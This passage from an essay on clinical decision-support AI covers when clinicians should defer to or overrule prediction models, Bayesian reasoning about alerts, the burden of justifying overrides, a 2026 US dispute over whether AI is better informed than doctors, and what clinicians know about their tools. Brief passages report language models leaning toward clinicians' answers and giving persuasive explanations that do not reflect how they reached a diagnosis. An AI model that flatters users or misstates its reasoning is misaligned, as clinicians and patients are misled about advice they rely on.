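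The comparison with drugs has a more practical weakness. A tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a prediction model's accuracy can vary with the patients, laboratory equipment and record-keeping habits. The sepsis model that ranked patients poorly in an outside test was already in use in hospitals. Drug companies usually have to show what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas developers of decision-support systems often show only that the output is accurate. These are good objections to many existing systems. They weaken London's argument less, because London already calls for evidence, and a hospital can answer most of them by continuing to test the system on its own patients.

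### Reasons the patient can weigh

Philosophers who demand reasons for a machine's recommendations may still accept that it is accurate. Bjerring and Busch, whose 2021 article Pozzi and colleagues discuss, think that a practitioner who wants to believe what is most likely to be true ought to align her verdict with a superior system's. But they also think that doing so would violate central principles of patient-centered medicine. If she can't see why the system recommends a full dose, she can't discuss the reasons with the patient, and the patient can't weigh them.

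According to Kempt and Nagel, doctors who ask a colleague for reasons want to hear which evidence and medical theories led to the diagnosis, and how the colleague weighed them. A description of the colleague's brain activity would be useless, and a list of a neural network's parameters is no better. Doctors can also challenge reasons, for example by saying, "You gave a lot of weight to the kidney disease, but that blood test is a year old."

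Some software shows which inputs most influenced an output. Kempt and Nagel accept that this information comes fairly close to a reason, but point out that the doctor interprets it and may read her own assumptions into it.

Doctors often can't give full reasons either. An experienced nurse may see that a child is seriously ill before she can say what is wrong. Pozzi and colleagues value this trained "gut feeling" and complain that people who argue from accuracy neglect it. But it's awkward to praise unexplained judgment in a nurse and reject it in a machine. A strict demand for reasons could also harm patients. If an opaque system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an intelligible one in 85, choosing the intelligible one means five more wrong answers per 100 patients.

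One reply is that the nurse can look at the child again, answer questions about her impression and take responsibility for it. This is a good argument for keeping a responsible person involved, but it doesn't show that the nurse should reject opaque advice. She can also give the patient a different kind of reason: "The program has been right for 90 out of 100 patients like you, and I see nothing that makes you an exception." A patient can weigh that, but it is less useful to Dr. Parker's patient, who fears bleeding and would want to know whether the system gave that risk little weight or had no information about it.

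### A colleague who can't argue back

Grote and Berens, in a 2020 article that Pozzi's and Kempt's papers both discuss, consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a skin lesion with similar confidence. Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they are equally competent to answer it and, usually, if they also have the same evidence. According to the "equal weight" view, each peer should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own, so a dermatologist who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the lesion is malignant should move to about 50 percent if the algorithm puts it at 80. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes how a hospital could do this for a list of diagnoses, by adding the clinician's probabilities to the algorithm's and rescaling the sum.

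Grote and Berens admit that a dermatologist can hardly know how much weight the algorithm deserves if she doesn't know how it works. They still think deferring to it "would seem like a reasonable choice", because developers have probably trained and validated the algorithm on the opinions of several experts.

Averaging can also give the wrong answer when the clinician and the system have different evidence. Suppose both start at a 50 percent probability of cancer, and separate evidence raises each estimate to 80 percent. The average is 80 percent. But evidence that raises a probability from 50 to 80 percent multiplies the odds by four, so two independent pieces multiply them by sixteen, raising the probability to 94 percent. If both relied on the same dark patch in the same photograph, 80 percent would be right.

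Clinicians disagree about whether the machine is a peer. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some users of AI for melanoma compared it to a more expert colleague, some to an equal, and some perhaps to a "less expert colleague". A patient interviewed for *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* rejected the comparison, saying that an AI's output was data, like a heart monitor reading, and that a second opinion had to come from somebody who had also looked at the data.

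Kempt and Nagel largely agree with him. Peers settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons, but a physician's reasons have no effect on a diagnostic system. This is less true of a language model, which will respond to her objections and may change its answer. But a model may also lean towards the clinician's answers, as Everett's group noticed, so it may change its answer only because she objected.

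To show why responsibility matters, Kempt and Nagel imagine a colleague with an excellent record who gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They say the physician may not simply adopt the diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. She might reasonably take it seriously and ask somebody else, which is what they recommend when a machine disagrees. Under their "rule of disagreement", a physician needs to do nothing more if the system confirms her diagnosis, but must get a second opinion from another physician if the system contradicts it. The rule would save work where second opinions are routine, as in German breast cancer screening. According to Weber, Renbarger and Dotan (2025), in *AI in Healthcare Seeds Big Dreams, Shadowed by Politics & Tight-Fisted Payers*, the investor Vinod Khosla does something similar as a patient. He asks ChatGPT first and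 sees another doctor if his own disagrees with it.

Pozzi and colleagues object that consulting a second physician takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lungs may not have. The second physician may also suggest a third treatment, leaving Dr. Parker with three opinions to reconcile. Kempt and Nagel wrote the rule for diagnoses, where a delay is often harmless, so these objections limit where the rule applies more than they refute it.

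The rule does not guarantee more correct decisions, either. In the earlier 100-case example, the clinician was right in 70 cases and the system in 80, and in 30 cases exactly one of them was right. Under the rule, those 30 go to a second physician, who must choose correctly in more than 20 for the team to be right more often than the system alone. The first clinician was right in only 10 of the 30, and a colleague with the same training may make many of the same mistakes. Nobody checks the other cases, even if the clinician and the system give the same wrong answer.

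Because of this last problem, Jongsma and Sand argue in *Agree to disagree* that a physician who agrees with the machine bears the same burden of proof as one who disagrees. Kempt and Nagel themselves foresee that a physician might adjust her diagnosis to match the machine's. They suggest that this could be prevented by software that responds only after she has made her diagnosis, or by an appeal to her professional ethics. The software seems the better safeguard, since an honest doctor can drift towards the machine's answer without noticing.

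### One alert and one examination

Pozzi and colleagues use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition of a true authority on a question, which is someone or something that gives people a reason to stop looking at other evidence. They don't think machines or clinicians should have that standing, and would rather treat a recommendation as one more piece of evidence. Probability theory shows how to combine it with the rest.

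On the sepsis ward with the lower alert threshold, 40 of the 135 flagged children have sepsis, so an alert is right about 30 percent of the time. The clinician examines one of these children and finds him playing and drinking normally. Suppose that 60 percent of flagged children without sepsis behave like this, but only 15 percent of those with it. Then 57 children without sepsis and 6 with it would behave this way, so the probability that this child has sepsis drops to 6 in 63, or about 10 percent.

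The same calculation in odds is shorter:

odds after the examination = odds after the alert × (how common the finding is in flagged children with sepsis ÷ how common it is in flagged children without it)

Here that means 40/95 × 1/4 = 10/95, or 10 septic children for every 95 others, which is again about 10 percent.

Suppose the reassuring finding is a normal heart rate, which across the whole ward is four times less common in septic children than in the others. The system has already used the heart rate, so if it flagged a child whose heart rate was normal, some other value must have been alarming enough to outweigh it. But among flagged children, a normal heart rate might be equally common with and without sepsis, say one in five. A clinician who still divides the odds of sepsis by four because the heart rate is normal is counting it twice.

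| Group of children | With sepsis | Without sepsis | Probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged children | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Flagged, playing and drinking normally (new evidence) | 6 | 57 | 10% |
| Flagged, normal heart rate (evidence the system has used) | 8 | 19 | 30% |

Most findings fall in between. A child who plays is also more likely to have a normal heart rate, so the clinician's impression partly repeats information the system already has. If playing were only half as common in flagged children with sepsis as in flagged children without it, the probability would fall to 17 percent instead of 10. She can't work out the overlap at the bedside, but a hospital could estimate it by recording the finding in a few hundred flagged children. At the very least, she needs to know which measurements the system uses. That is much less to ask for than an explanation of its reasoning,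 and developers could usually provide it.

The clinician can be right to follow an alert that is probably false, even when a sound estimate puts the chance of sepsis at 10 percent. If she treats all 63 children who are playing and drinking normally, 6 get treatment for sepsis and 57 get antibiotics they don't need. That is worth doing if one untreated case of sepsis is worse than 9.5 unnecessary courses of antibiotics. She may also have a better option than treating the child now or ignoring the alert, such as looking at the child again in an hour.

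### What justifies an override

The most obvious ground for overruling the system is a fact that affects the prediction but is missing from the system's data. For example, a nurse may know that a child's heart was racing because he had just been screaming about a needle. If the system already reduces its recommended dose for kidney disease, a doctor who reduces it again for the same reason counts the disease twice.

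A clinician may also overrule the system because the patient is unlike the people whose records it learned from. Pozzi and colleagues imagine that the embolism system compares the patient with other stable, generally healthy patients, who did best on a full dose. That comparison looks doubtful for someone with kidney disease who has bled before. But every patient is unusual in some way, so the clinician needs a reason to think that this difference matters. She may also have seen very few such patients herself, in which case she would have little reason to trust her alternative even if she had reason to distrust the recommendation.

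A known fault can justify ignoring the output altogether. For example, the blood sample may have come from another patient, or a new laboratory machine may report its results in a different unit. The system's good record is then no reassurance, because it was built on correct data. But the clinician needs to know about the fault, because overruling the system on mere suspicion can be dangerous. At Alton Towers, a British amusement park, a human overruled a computerized safety system on a rollercoaster and five people were seriously injured. Pozzi and colleagues use this example because they found little research on patients harmed when somebody wrongly overruled a medical AI.

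The patient's own values can justify an override even if the system is right about the facts. Dr. Parker's patient may accept that a full dose offers the best protection against the clot and still refuse it for fear of bleeding. But Dr. Parker has to ask, because if she assumes that a 75-year-old would rather avoid treatment, she is overruling the system with her own values instead of the patient's.

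A hunch is harder to classify. Bjerring and Busch say that practical know-how may help explain why a practitioner can be "excused" for departing from a superior system, which implies that the departure still needs an excuse. A hospital could instead treat hunches like any other finding. If clinicians recorded their impression of each flagged child before the test results came back, the hospital could learn how much more often they wrote "he looks fine to me" about healthy children than about septic ones, and weight the hunch accordingly.

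### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a justified override in 1954. Suppose a formula predicts, from facts such as age and profession, that a professor has a 90 percent chance of going to the movies tonight. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick with the formula, because the accident is too rare for the formula to include, anybody can verify it, and it will almost certainly keep him from going.

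Meehl was mostly a critic of clinical judgment, though, and his broken-leg example gives clinicians less support for overruling a formula than it seems to. In a 1989 article in Science, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that people who are free to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions and do worse than if they had always followed it. Few of the special circumstances that clinicians notice predict the outcome as strongly as a broken leg does.

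Suppose a system chooses between two answers and is right in 90 of 100 cases. Every override then either corrects an error or replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

| Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Total right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 92 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 90 |
| 20 | 6 | 14 | 82 |

The clinician in the last row has skill, because her 20 overrides catch 6 of the 10 errors, while 20 random overrides would be expected to catch only 2. She still lowers the number of correct decisions by 8, because her other 14 overrides are wrong. Overrides help only if more than half of them are correct. She may not notice the harm, since the six patients she rescued are easy to remember and she may never hear about some of the other 14.

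The argument depends on the system being right most of the time. Sepsis alerts on the ward are right in only 30 percent of cases, so a clinician who dismissed all of them would be right 95 times in 135. But she would also leave 40 septic children untreated, so a hospital should not judge her by how often she is right. For alerts like these, she has to compare the harm of following the alert with the harm of dismissing it, as with the 63 children.

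### Who has to justify the decision?

Braun and colleagues' *Primer* says that hopes for these systems may shift the burden of proof to a clinician who departs from the output. Kempt and Nagel agree and explain how. Two doctors who disagree can ask each other for reasons, but a machine can't give any, so a doctor who disagrees with one has to do all the justifying. Kempt and Nagel cite Braun as denying that the burden shifts, although the *Primer* says that it might.

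According to Braun and colleagues, such a shift could be part of responsible practice under two conditions. There must be sound evidence that, in the particular context, relying on the system serves the patient's needs better than the alternatives. People, above all the clinician together with the patient, must also deliberate about the remaining risks and uncertainties.

The condition about evidence is sensible, and few current systems meet it. In Kenya, the physicians' panel approved of more than nine in ten red alerts, but the trial did not show that patients recovered better with the tool. This evidence would justify asking clinicians to read the alerts, but it hardly justifies presuming that a clinician who closes one is wrong. If nobody has tested an imported sepsis model locally, there would not even be grounds for asking clinicians to read its alerts.

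When there is good evidence of a system's accuracy, a clinician can use it to estimate how strong her reasons for overruling the system must be. If a yes-or-no recommendation is right 80 percent of the time, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1. A finding that is four times less likely when the recommendation is right than when it is wrong only makes the odds even. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, the finding must be 19 times less likely to make the odds even. Because overruling a more accurate system takes stronger evidence, a hospital that requires the same written justification for every override will require too much for some systems and too little for others.

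If clinicians have to write down their reasons only when they disagree with the system, they have an incentive to agree. The condition about deliberation guards against this. Jongsma and Sand's symmetry would remove the incentive by requiring reasons for agreement too, but clinicians don't have time to justify every decision in writing. A hospital that asks for reasons on a random sample of dismissed alerts could also sample accepted ones.

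Braun and colleagues also dislike calling the clinician's choice "deviance", because the word implies that there is one right course of action, and in Dr. Parker's case there may not be. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the recommendation might lead her to reconsider and offer a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. She would then have neither followed nor overruled the system, and the disagreement would have been useful. But a compromise isn't automatically safer. If the patient needed either the full treatment or none, a short course could combine the disadvantages of both.

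### "Better informed than any doctor"

These questions became a public dispute in the United States in the autumn of 2026. On August 17, JAMA published an essay by Khosla and Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and cancer specialist at the University of Pennsylvania. They considered five basic cognitive tasks in medicine and concluded, as quoted by epocrates, that it "is unsettling but seems probable" that AI alone will provide better care in the near future than physicians or physician-controlled hybrids. Their argument resembles Meehl's. As Medical Economics summarizes it, once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, a physician who steps back in can make care worse.

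On September 29, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a conference of his Make America Healthy Again movement that AI could offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". He said that a patient's record may run to a thousand pages and that a doctor with six minutes for a visit can't read it. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) also reports Kennedy saying that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. An OpenAI executive said much the same at the conference. But a malpractice insurer quoted by Littrell sees more legal danger, for now, in following AI against the standard of care.

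The next day, six physician organizations, including the AMA and the American College of Physicians, issued a joint statement that named nobody. They objected to claims that AI is inherently better informed than physicians, and to the suggestion that people can't trust physicians to decide without consulting it. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust". Physicians see patients in context, ask them questions and take responsibility for their care. The organizations welcomed AI as a source of new tools and insights, but said setting it against physicians did not help.

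AMA chief executive John Whyte had already made the fair criticism that some of the studies behind the JAMA essay were simulations. He was less convincing when he asked, in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't, but their preference is weak evidence of which treatment would be better.

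Kennedy's thousand pages are a good reason to let a machine read the record, but they don't show that the doctor should accept its conclusion. She may have learned something in those six minutes that the record doesn't contain. The physicians' statement describes what doctors add to a decision, but gives no evidence that overruling an accurate system does more good than harm. Prasad, a physician, writes in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* that it is "absolutely" possible for doctors to override AI and worsen outcomes.

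Both sides also have a stake in the question. Khosla was OpenAI's first venture investor, and OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor the conference. The physician organizations represent people whose income and standing depend on the answer.

Despite his essay, Emanuel rejects Kennedy's version of the argument. Kennedy had told the conference that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny". Stolberg's *AI is ‘better informed’ than doctors, US health secretary Kennedy says* reports his suggestion that AI might contradict the experts on masks and vaccines. Emanuel replied in KSAT's *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (2026) that AI aggregates the medical literature and case studies, so it gives patients medical expertise. A spokesperson for Kennedy's department answered that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use", and that Kennedy wants people to use AI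 to understand their own health data and make better decisions with their doctors.

If Emanuel is right about where the answers come from, a chatbot is also a less independent second opinion than Kennedy supposes.

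## How much do clinicians know about the systems they use?

A clinician could finish a course on AI without learning whether the sepsis system on her ward uses heart rate. People who say that clinicians should "understand AI" may mean any of four things.

| What she might know | Example for a sepsis alert | Who could tell her |
|---|---|---|
| How such systems work in general | Models learn patterns from old records and can repeat the mistakes in them | A teacher or a textbook |
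| How the developer built and tested this system | It learned from adults in three city hospitals and uses heart rate but not skin color | The developer |
| How well it performs on patients like hers | Among children on this ward, 30 percent of alerts are right | Her hospital, if somebody keeps count |
| Why it gave this output | It flagged this boy mainly because of his blood pressure | Possibly nobody |

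### Why a user can understand AI but not the output

The basic method for training a prediction model is easy to learn. The software starts with more or less arbitrary numbers, predicts the outcome for a past patient, compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many thousands of records. Developers train nearly every such model this way, so knowing the method explains very little about a single prediction. A large network may combine millions of these numbers to score one patient, and its developer can see all of them and still be unable to say what most of them contribute.

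Braun and colleagues point out that a system can be opaque in two ways. Users may be unable to see which calculations, rules and parameters it used to compute an output. They may also be unable to see why the output holds, meaning what connects the patient's data with the predicted illness. A system that only finds correlations doesn't have to reveal that connection.

Clinicians can understand how a model calculates a score without knowing why its inputs predict the outcome. Suppose a simple model adds three points to a child's sepsis score if staff took a blood culture at night. Anyone can follow the sum, but a blood culture doesn't cause sepsis. Perhaps doctors on that ward order one at night only when a child worries them. The extra points would then reflect their worry, and the model would do badly in a hospital that takes cultures from every child.

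When a neural network makes a diagnosis from a photograph of the retina, nobody can follow its arithmetic, but an eye doctor can sometimes look at the photograph, see the small bleeds and know why the diagnosis is right.

A model's computation is hard to understand partly because its inputs act in combination. Suppose a model puts the risk of sepsis at 10 percent for a child with a normal heart rate and temperature, 12 percent if only one of them is high, and 40 percent if both are. The system flags a child with both, and the doctor asks how much the heart rate contributed. A high heart rate adds 2 percentage points in a child without a fever and 28 in a child with one. One common method of explanation averages the two, so the screen would show 15 points for the heart rate and 15 for the temperature. Those figures add up to the full 30-point increase, but the doctor couldn't tell from them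 that neither sign matters much on its own. She could look at all four risks instead, but a model with 50 yes-or-no inputs would have more than a thousand trillion combinations to look at.

### What clinicians know when somebody tests them

Researchers seldom test what clinicians know about AI. The review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found 76 studies that assessed participants' knowledge. Only 10 scored answers to factual questions, while the other 66 asked participants to rate their own knowledge.

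The available test results are mixed. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 349 Saudi nurses, faculty and students averaged 7.37 out of 10 on a test of AI knowledge. People who scored higher also tended to view AI more favorably, but that doesn't show they were better at spotting its errors. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* cites a study of Egyptian nursing personnel in which 58 percent had unsatisfactory knowledge of AI, and rightly warns against applying that figure to nurses elsewhere.

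Vimalananda's *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Training Needs for AI in Primary Care* reports an October 2025 survey that asked primary care clinicians in the US Veterans Health Administration to define AI. Very few of the 170 respondents gave an accurate technical definition, although two-thirds used AI and more than four in five considered themselves early adopters of new technology. Only 17 percent of the clinicians who received the survey answered it. If clinicians interested in AI were more likely to reply, the others may know even less.

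A clinician who can't define machine learning may still use a tool safely. A nurse, for example, may know that one alarm goes off whenever a child cries. Tests of general knowledge about AI don't measure this familiarity with particular tools, so a doctor could do well on one and still have no idea which patients' data were used to train her sepsis model. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, health systems seldom require or test the skills clinicians would need to evaluate a tool themselves, such as interpreting its results in outside hospitals or checking whether it works equally well for different groups.

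There seem to be almost no studies of whether clinicians know their own tool's training data, error rate or intended use. The closest evidence concerns more basic facts. In *Optimistic and ambivalent attitudes toward clinical artificial intelligence*, 35.4 percent of 260 staff at a Turkish public hospital weren't sure whether their workplace used AI systems. A European Society of Radiology survey, cited in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, found that 29 percent of those who had put AI devices into use considered themselves familiar with the EU's device regulation and the rules for monitoring devices after sale.

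*The I-KAPCAM-AI-Q* (2025), by Cofini, Piccardi and colleagues, presents an Italian questionnaire in which physicians rate their knowledge of AI and then answer factual questions about it. Researchers can compare the two sets of answers to see whether the confident physicians are also the knowledgeable ones. A hospital could add three questions about the software on its own wards.

### What they think they know

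Clinicians' self-ratings vary a great deal with the wording of the question, because it is easier to feel able to evaluate AI in general than to say what one would look for. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses*, nurses rated themselves on four aspects of AI literacy and gave themselves the highest marks for evaluating AI, averaging 5.4 out of 7. The veterans' clinicians were asked a more specific question, and only 36.5 percent felt confident describing possible sources of bias in AI.

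Senior clinicians don't seem more confident than students that they understand AI. In *Artificial intelligence and ChatGPT literacy among surgical healthcare professionals*, 34 percent of consultants and specialists agreed that they had a basic understanding of how AI works, compared with 44 percent of medical students. The students may know more, or the consultants may be more aware of what they don't know.

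Few clinicians have had any training to base their confidence on. Of the veterans' clinicians, 26.5 percent had received some. *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology* surveyed 25 cancer doctors in Luxembourg in 2026. All had used a language model, and five had used one to support clinical decisions, but 22 had no formal training in AI. In *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening*, about nine in ten respondents called their training on AI inadequate, yet 74 percent were at least somewhat confident that they could explain the term to a layperson. These answers may be consistent, since explaining a term takes much less knowledge than judging a recommendation.

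*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 people who work in intensive care, emergency departments and other acute care at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Of these, 79 percent said that understanding AI outputs increases their trust, and 47 percent agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Three-quarters would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44 percent would for a critically ill one.

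These figures describe attitudes more than experience, because only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice. Eleven clinicians also gave interviews and compared mock alerts that recommended a different intravenous fluid for infected patients. Seven preferred alerts that linked to the evidence. Several of the researchers were involved in a trial of the system behind the alerts and acknowledge that this could have made them favor it.

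A clinician who understands a bad system ought to trust it less, so the 79 percent alone is not a good reason for a hospital to explain its systems in order to raise trust. Explanations that raise trust in good and bad systems alike would help the vendor more than the patient.

Convenience may raise trust in AI as much as understanding does. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed 80 people in radiation oncology, 85 percent of whom used AI, mostly to outline organs and tumors on scans. On a six-point scale, they rated their understanding at 3.44 and their trust at 3.55. Trust correlated with time savings (0.57) about as strongly as with understanding (0.51). These correlations don't differ significantly, so understanding may matter just as much, although Sohn and colleagues conclude that trust comes from useful experience rather than technical comprehension. People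 who used AI did not report significantly more understanding than those who didn't, which suggests that people learn little about how the software works just by using it. Eight of the 68 users weren't sure what part AI played in their decisions.

### What comes with the software

Developers can describe a system in a model card, a short document that sets out its purpose, training data, test results and known limits. A "Model Facts" label gives clinicians similar information on one page, like a nutrition label. Regulators also publish summaries of some devices they have cleared, including how the manufacturer tested them.

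Clinicians mostly ask about the patients whose data trained a model, rather than how the algorithm works. The people interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* most wanted to compare their own patient with those patients. Half of the 18 radiologists in *From resistance to reliance* also asked about the training data. Most said they didn't need the full technical details, and many compared AI to an MRI scanner, which radiologists can use well if they know enough physics to recognize when something has gone wrong.

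The comparison with a scanner works less well for prediction models, because their faults can be harder to see. A faulty scanner often produces streaks or blurs that a trained clinician recognizes. A sepsis model trained without data from children will still produce a normal-looking score for a child. A radiologist quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

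*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* lists questions that potential users ask vendors, with suggested answers. The vendor should state what the tool is for, who was in the training and test data, how accurate it was, what its limits are and how people might misuse it. These answers would be useful, but they include nothing about the buyer's own hospital. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* also tells clinicians to ask how common the disease was in the test data and how the results apply to their own patients.

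That question matters even if every number on the label is correct. For example, the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* estimates that 40 to 50 percent of alerts from software that looks for bleeding in the brain are false among unselected emergency patients. The table shows how an invented tool with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity would perform on 1,000 patients of each kind.

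| | Unselected emergency patients (10% have a bleed) | High-risk patients (36% have a bleed) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 90 | 324 |
| False alarms | 90 | 64 |
| Correct all-clears | 810 | 576 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 36 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 50% | 84% |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.9% |

According to the meta-analysis, the software has the greatest clinical value in high-risk patients, such as elderly people who have fallen. That is fair for alerts, but in the invented example, an all-clear is almost five times as likely to be wrong in this group. A doctor who had learned to rely on an all-clear in an ordinary emergency department would trust it too much in a trauma unit, and she would find no warning on the label.

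Hospitals often can't compare the performance figures for different products. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined products approved in Japan and found reported sensitivities from 55 to 100 percent and specificities from 2.2 to 97.6 percent. At a specificity of 2.2 percent, software flags 978 of 1,000 healthy people. The manufacturer may have deliberately set a very low threshold, and the results for software that detects COVID-19 did depend on the threshold. But companies had used different study designs, outcomes and measures, so a buyer could not easily tell whether a low figure was due to a poor product or an unusual test.

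The Japanese review also found that developers had tested 12 products with physicians and reported a significant improvement for all 12. The gains tended to be larger for less experienced physicians. In one study, the software raised the area under the curve from 0.65 to 0.70 for junior neurosurgeons and from 0.80 to 0.82 for experienced radiologists. A label that gives only the average gain would understate the benefit for less experienced physicians and overstate it for experienced ones.

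### Do explanations help users catch errors?

Since documents describe a system in general, developers often add explanations to help users judge single outputs. An early large test of this was the experiment with a biased model mentioned earlier, which Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. Explanations reduced the loss of accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, even though they marked the parts of a chest X-ray that had most influenced the model, so clinicians could in principle have noticed when it was relying on something irrelevant.

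Language models can give explanations in words, which should be easier to judge than a colored patch. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 cases from a New England Journal of Medicine image quiz, typing each diagnosis rather than picking it from a list. Each case included a few lines about the patient and at least one CT or MRI image.

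One group had no help from a language model. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis (a chain of thought).

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% confidence interval) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
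|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first choice | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column come from separate figures for cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed about three in ten wrong diagnoses whether they saw an explanation or only the diagnosis. Explanations may have done more to help them accept correct advice. They followed 91 to 94 percent of correct diagnoses that came with an explanation, compared with 81 to 90 percent of those without one.

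The model also got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups of radiologists. The researchers checked for this in two ways, with different results. When they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still scored higher. When they kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, that group scored 94.0 percent, compared with 89.6 percent for the diagnosis alone and 95.8 percent for the ranked list, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

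The step-by-step group saw only four wrong diagnoses, so the trial is a better test of whether explanations improve overall accuracy than of whether they help users catch errors. It gives clearer evidence of a problem with ranked lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists who see five named possibilities take the list as complete and stop thinking of others. The radiologists didn't seem to notice this problem, since they rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chooses a format based on staff preference may choose badly.

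### Why the explanation may not be the real reason

Language models write explanations the same way they write everything else. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* describes them as networks that learn to predict the next word, without causal models of disease in the human sense. If a doctor asks why the model chose pneumonia, it produces words that plausibly follow her question and the diagnosis. Medical texts contain many good arguments for pneumonia, so the answer will usually read well, whether or not those arguments affected the choice.

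An argument that the model writes before it names a diagnosis is more likely to be the real reason for it than one written afterward, because each new word depends on the text so far. But other details of the case can also influence the diagnosis without appearing in the argument. A hospital could test for this by submitting the same case many times and changing only the patient's type of insurance. If the diagnosis regularly changes with the insurance and no explanation mentions it, the explanations are leaving out a factor that influenced the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues themselves cite research in which explanations did not match how the model had reached its decision, so explanations are a poor way to check a model's reasoning.

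A doctor can't rely on the tone of an explanation either. In *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, several language models gave inaccurate but persuasive explanations for wrong diagnoses. A model's stated confidence may not help much. In *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance*, GPT-4o got 88 of 120 questions right on a Polish vascular surgery exam, but its confidence ratings did not reliably predict which answers were correct, and it gave several wrong answers the highest rating. Both studies are small and used models that developers have since replaced, so a hospital would have to repeat such tests on the model it uses.

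An explanation can be useful even if it isn't the real reason for the output, as long as it gives the clinician something to check. A radiologist can look for a ring-shaped lesion in the left frontal lobe, but she can't check an "overall picture consistent with infection". She needs to compare the explanation with the scan as well as ask whether it makes sense. In the radiology trial, every wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step format came with a wrong explanation, so an explanation could support its diagnosis and still be wrong about the patient.

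### Which knowledge helps most?

The most useful thing for a clinician to know is probably how well the system performs on patients like hers, because she can act on that without understanding the computation. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician was right in 70 and the system in 80. Suppose 60 of the patients are under 70 years old, and the system is right in 54 of those cases and the clinician in 42. In the 40 cases with older patients, the system is right in 26 and the clinician in 28. If she follows the system for the younger patients and her own judgment for the older ones, she is right in 82 cases, two more than the system alone. If she knew only the system's overall accuracy of 80 percent, she would do best to follow it every time.

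Hospitals will find it hard to measure a system's accuracy for patients like the one being treated, because the more closely a group must match that patient, the fewer people it contains. With only 40 older patients, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval around the system's accuracy would run from about 50 to 80 percent, which is far too wide to show that the clinician does better.

Where local figures are missing, the next best thing is for a clinician to know how the developer built the system. She can learn from the list of inputs which of her observations the system can't have used, and from the training population when to be wary of its record. She needs some general knowledge to understand either, but that knowledge isn't enough on its own. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice they received contained errors. The training could perhaps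 spend more time on probability. In University of Maryland's *Why Doctors May Not Be Prepared for Artificial Intelligence*, Katherine Goodman says that doctors don't need to be math or computer experts but do need a basic grasp of what an algorithm does in terms of probability and risk. The brain-bleed example supports her view, since a doctor can work out that table without knowing about neural networks.

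An explanation of a single output ranks last, unless it points to something the clinician can quickly check. But this ranking is based mostly on arithmetic and indirect evidence. No trial seems to have given clinicians each kind of knowledge separately and then counted both the wrong outputs they rejected and the correct ones they kept. Such a trial would need little more than a set of written cases and several versions of the same screen, one with a label, one with the system's local record and one with an explanation.

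## What does the law assume that the user understands?

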